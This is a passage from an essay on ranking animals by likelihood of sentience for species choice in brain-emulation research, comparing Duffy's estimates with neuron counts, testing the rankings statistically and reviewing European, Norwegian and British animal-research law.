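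The median welfare ranges also put the octopus below the chicken and the mouse, but Duffy's mean welfare ranges put it above the chicken. Among the four animals on the list that have welfare ranges of their own, the order by mean, from lowest to highest, is honeybee, carp, chicken, octopus, which is also their order by neuron count. The order stays the same when Duffy leaves out the neuron model, so the match isn't a result of including neuron counts.

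### A rank correlation of 0.82

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in place) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of animals. Going down the table, the places by neuron count and by median probability differ by 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 0, 2 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 30, so the correlation is 1 − 180 ÷ 990, or 0.82.

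Much of this apparently strong agreement comes from the ends of the list, since almost any measure would put a nematode first and a human last. The following table shows the calculation repeated with different figures and with fewer animals.

| Change | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| Give the ant 250,000 neurons | 0.79 |
| Leave out the octopus's arms | 0.83 |
| Give the carp 130 million neurons, like the corrected salmon | 0.76 |
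| Rank the mouse just below the octopus on probability | 0.85 |
| Rank the carp just above the honeybee on probability | 0.88 |
| Use the 95th percentile instead of the median | 0.87 |
| Drop the mouse and the human | 0.71 |
| Drop the nematode too | 0.57 |
| Keep only the ant, fruit fly, honeybee, cockroach and carp | −0.10 |

Disputes about the neuron counts have little effect on the correlation, which falls only to 0.73 even when all three changes to the counts are combined in the least favourable way. The choice of animals affects it far more. Among the five animals in the middle, neuron count does not help a committee judge which of two has the higher median.

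But five animals are too few to show that the two measures are unrelated. Moving the carp above the honeybee raises the last figure from −0.10 to 0.40. If the cockroach were also tied with the fruit fly, the correlation for the full list would be 0.93. The disagreement between the two orders therefore depends heavily on where the carp and the cockroach belong, and there are reasons to doubt Duffy's figures for both.

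### Which changes survive the uncertainty

Ten animals make 45 pairs. Neuron count and median probability put 37 of them in the same order and reverse the other eight:

- The cockroach falls below the ant, the fruit fly and the honeybee.
- The carp falls below the fruit fly and the honeybee.
- The octopus falls below the chicken and the mouse.
- The chicken falls below the mouse.

The ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile overlap in all eight pairs, so this test does not confirm any of the reversals. For example, the cockroach's range runs from 0.018 to 0.570 and the fruit fly's from 0.067 to 0.919.

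The ranges also overlap in most of the pairs where the two orderings agree. Without the human, whose score is fixed, there are 36 pairs, and the ranges are completely separate in only seven: the nematode is below the octopus, the chicken and the mouse, and the ant and the cockroach are both below the chicken and the mouse. Neuron count gives the same order in all seven.

However, requiring that two animals' ranges not overlap is a strict test of their order, because the uncertainties about different animals aren't independent. The same three researchers supplied the starting estimates for most of these animals. Someone who is sceptical that cockroaches are sentient is probably sceptical about bees too, but may still be confident that bees are more likely to be sentient. Two ranges can therefore overlap almost entirely even when everyone agrees on the order.

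A less strict test checks whether one animal scores at least as high as another at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Six of the eight reversals pass, and the two involving the carp fail. The octopus's reversals depend on a tie, since the scores for the octopus, chicken and pig all stop at exactly 0.990, which looks like a ceiling in the program.

Passing the test only shows that Duffy's numbers are consistent. Other ways of judging the evidence rank the cockroach differently. In *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*, Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023) count the criteria each insect meets, which puts the cockroach level with the fly and ahead of the bee. The cockroach stays ahead of the bee even after *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* adds a fifth criterion to the bee's count.

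Evidence also comes from drug experiments. *Cockroaches as an Emerging Invertebrate Model in Bioscience Research* describes an experiment in which hissing cockroaches reacted to heat by lifting their legs, trying to escape and hissing. Gabapentin, which dulls responses to harm in vertebrates, altered these reactions.

It would take a great deal of new research to change the cockroach's place in Duffy's order. Duffy's update is so weak that multiplying an animal's probability by a given factor requires multiplying its total of traits by that factor to the fourth power. The fruit fly's median is 1.79 times the cockroach's, so the cockroach would need about ten times its present total of traits to match the fly. The ant would need nearly four times its own.

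Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, anaesthetised black garden ants and either cut off one foot, burnt it or left it alone. They then put the ants on a slowly warming plate. Four days after the injury, ants that had lost a foot started to speed up at 36°C, while uninjured ants did so at 38°C. Among insects, researchers had previously found this kind of lasting sensitivity only in fruit flies.

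The results for the burnt ants were less consistent. By the fourth day, they sped up only at 40°C, a higher temperature than for the uninjured ants, but they began to spend more time moving at a lower temperature than the uninjured ants did. In a separate test, 13 of 30 burnt ants limped 20 minutes after the anaesthetic, compared with one of 30 uninjured ants. This may count against the old claim that insects don't limp, but the ants may have limped only because a burnt foot works badly.

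A committee that had ranked the ant below the fly partly because of the fly experiments should now see less difference between them. The new result would barely change Duffy's order. It wouldn't change a count of criteria either, since becoming more sensitive after an injury doesn't meet any of the eight. The committee can't rely on a formula to update its ranking and has to read such studies itself.

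### Best guess or upper bound

A committee that wants to know which animal is more likely to be sentient would naturally use the median, while one more worried about being badly wrong might prefer the 95th percentile. The two orders are similar. The honeybee moves the most, from sixth place to fourth.

The gaps between the animals change much more. A fruit fly is 82 times as likely to be sentient as a nematode by the median estimates, about seven times by the means, and only 3.4 times by the 95th percentiles. If the medians are right, a laboratory that starts with worms avoids nearly all the risk of starting with flies, but if the 95th percentiles are right, it would lose that advantage by running four copies of the worm.

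The upper bound is also nearly useless for distinguishing animals that rank close together. The honeybee, carp and fruit fly are all between 0.905 and 0.919, and the octopus, chicken and mouse can't be told apart. Wide disagreement about an animal is enough to push its upper bound close to 1, so the bound partly reflects that disagreement.

The 95th percentile reflects some risks that the median hides. Duffy's medians for earthworms and sea hares (large marine slugs) are nearly equal, at 0.041 and 0.040, but the 95th percentile is 0.244 for the earthworm and 0.384 for the sea hare. A cautious committee therefore has a reason to prefer the earthworm.

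A sensible compromise is to use the mean to order the animals and the upper bound to decide how carefully to treat each one. The mean is the right figure for calculating expected harm, and it gives the same order as the median except that the carp and the fruit fly swap places. A fly emulation with an upper bound of 0.919 deserves protection from needless unpleasant experiences even if it comes early in the order.

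A ranking isn't enough to choose between species when the numbers of animals differ. Suppose a laboratory could answer the same question with 10 mice or 50 carp, and the experiment would lower each animal's welfare by the same fraction of its range. Using the pig's figures for the mouse, Duffy's median welfare ranges give totals of 5.1 for the mice and 4.4 for the carp, so the carp look like the better choice. The means give 4.8 for the mice and 8.8 for the carp. On those figures the committee should choose the mice, even though a carp ranks below a mouse on every measure in the table.

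### Animals nobody has studied

Most animals a laboratory might propose are not on Duffy's list, and little is known about many of them. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* looked for six behavioural signs of pain in insects, crustaceans, spiders and their relatives. It found evidence of all six in both insects and crustaceans, but of only two in spiders (learning to avoid harm and shedding a limb). It found no supporting studies for millipedes or horseshoe crabs.

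Gaps like these may already affect the figures. The spider's 95th percentile in Duffy's results is 0.521, lower than for any of the four insects on the list.

The gaps also tend to be in the traits most relevant to suffering. Rethink Priorities found that many of the least studied traits were affective, meaning related to emotion. An animal can have a long record of experiments on learning and navigation but almost none on whether anything bothers it.

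For an animal with well-studied relatives, the committee could use the highest score among those relatives until someone tests the animal itself. Beetles, for example, met fewer than three criteria in the review of insects, but Crump and colleagues list them among the groups that scientists have barely investigated. Treating a beetle like a fly would be reasonable until there is evidence of a difference.

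This makes little-studied animals look risky, which is uncomfortable for a laboratory that wants to use one, but the laboratory can pay for the missing experiments. If it could instead treat the lack of research as a sign of low risk, it would have a reason not to run them.

For an animal with no well-studied relatives, the committee may have to fall back on the neuron count. The count can distinguish an animal like a nematode from one like a mouse, but it is of little use for finer distinctions.

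### Grouping animals in tiers

If the evidence can't separate animals that are next to each other in the ordering, the committee can sort the animals into groups instead. The table above suggests three groups for the nonhuman animals.

| Tier | Animals | Neurons | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest concern | Nematode | 302 | 0.268 |
| Middle | Ant, cockroach, fruit fly, honeybee | 100,000 to 1.2 million | 0.570 to 0.919 |
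| Highest concern | Carp, mouse, chicken, octopus | 14 million to 500 million | 0.912 to 0.990 |

The carp is in the top tier because it is an adult vertebrate and its own score is very doubtful. That score alone would place it with the insects.

With the carp in the top tier, neuron count and evidence give the same three tiers. The counts differ widely at both boundaries. The ant has about 330 times as many neurons as the nematode, and the carp has more than 11 times as many as the cockroach. All eight reversals are then either within a tier or due to the carp's doubtful score. A committee that used tiers would give each animal the same treatment whichever method it followed.

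The two orderings agree partly by luck, because the list leaves out animals on which they would differ. A larval zebrafish has roughly 100,000 neurons, which puts it near the ant by count, but it is a vertebrate and more closely related to the carp. A newly hatched fruit fly larva is closer to the nematode than to the ant by neuron count, but fly larvae got the same grade as adult bees in the review of insects. Both larvae are popular candidates for early emulation, and for them the committee has to choose between the count and the evidence. The evidence is the better guide because it concerns the animals themselves.

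Tiers work best when the committee would apply the same precautions to every animal in a group. If flies and bees would get the same review and the same limits on unpleasant stimuli, the committee doesn't need to decide which ranks fifth and which sixth. The laboratory can then choose between them on scientific grounds, and will usually choose the fly because it has the better map. The severity of the experiment will also probably matter more than the choice of insect. By Duffy's mean estimates, a bee is about 1.8 times as likely as a cockroach to be sentient, but one experiment can easily be ten times as unpleasant as another.

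The drawback of tiers is that two animals with nearly equal scores can fall on either side of a boundary and come under very different rules. A laboratory will be tempted to pick an animal just below the boundary. Moving an animal up whenever its tier is in doubt reduces this temptation but leads to some unnecessary caution.

### The European rule on choosing a species

European law required scientists to consider an animal's capacity to suffer long before anyone proposed doing so for emulations. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) governs the use of animals in research. Under Article 13, scientists choosing between procedures must select those that are likely to give satisfactory results and that best meet three requirements: using as few animals as possible, using animals with the "lowest capacity to experience pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm", and causing as little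 of these as possible.

The earlier rule, in the 1986 *EU Directive on Protection Of Animals Used For Research*, preferred animals with the "lowest degree of neurophysiological sensitivity". A laboratory could perhaps have defended interpreting that phrase as neuron count or some measure of complexity. The current rule concerns what the animal can experience, so a neuron count is relevant only as evidence of that.

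Article 13 gives no method for measuring the capacity to suffer or for weighing its requirements against each other. In the example of 10 mice or 50 carp, the first requirement favours using the mice and the second may favour using the carp, so an ethics committee has to decide how much weight to give each requirement.

The rule is also limited to the animals the directive covers, which are live cephalopods and live nonhuman vertebrates, including larvae that can feed themselves and mammal foetuses in the last third of their development. Of the ten animals listed, it covers the carp, the mouse, the chicken and the octopus, which are exactly the animals in the top tier. It leaves out the nematode and all four insects, as well as spiders and crabs. The larval zebrafish is covered once it can feed itself, although it has no more neurons than an ant.

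A European Parliament text (2009) called it desirable to include specific invertebrate species where there was scientific evidence that they might be able to suffer, but the only invertebrates the final version covered were cephalopods.

Because of this boundary, the rule can't rank a fly against a bee, and a laboratory that switches from mice to flies is no longer using animals the directive protects. The switch may well reduce expected suffering, but nobody is obliged to check. Crump and colleagues advise against blanket recommendations to replace vertebrates with insects.

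Within its scope, the directive already has tiers of protection. Laboratories may not use great apes except under an emergency clause. They may use other primates only for certain purposes, and only if no other species would do. The reasons given are that primates are closely related to humans, have highly developed social skills and matter a great deal to the public. These tiers don't follow neuron counts. A marmoset has about 640 million neurons and a pig about 2.2 billion, but the marmoset gets stricter protection.

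Under the directive, killing an animal solely for its organs or tissues doesn't count as a procedure. The rule on choosing a species may therefore not apply when a laboratory kills a mouse only to map its brain for emulation, although the directive still requires a humane death. Recording from the brain of a living mouse would normally be a procedure. An emulation isn't a live animal, so the directive doesn't protect it. Scientists must use a satisfactory method without live animals wherever possible, so they would have to use a mouse emulation if it were good enough.

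Other countries' laws cover different animals. The *Norwegian Animal Welfare Act* covers vertebrates, decapods, squid, octopuses and honeybees, but no other insects. The choice of honeybees fits Duffy's medians, where they rank highest among insects, but not the count of criteria, where flies and cockroaches score higher. Honeybees may be included more because people keep them than because of either measure.

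Britain recognised decapods as sentient in 2022, but its law on animal experiments, which protects carp, still doesn't protect them. *Regulation of decapods* (Reynolds, 2026), a March letter from a Home Office official, sets out a gradual approach that begins with industry-led welfare standards and voluntary reporting. The government will consider legal protection only after that.
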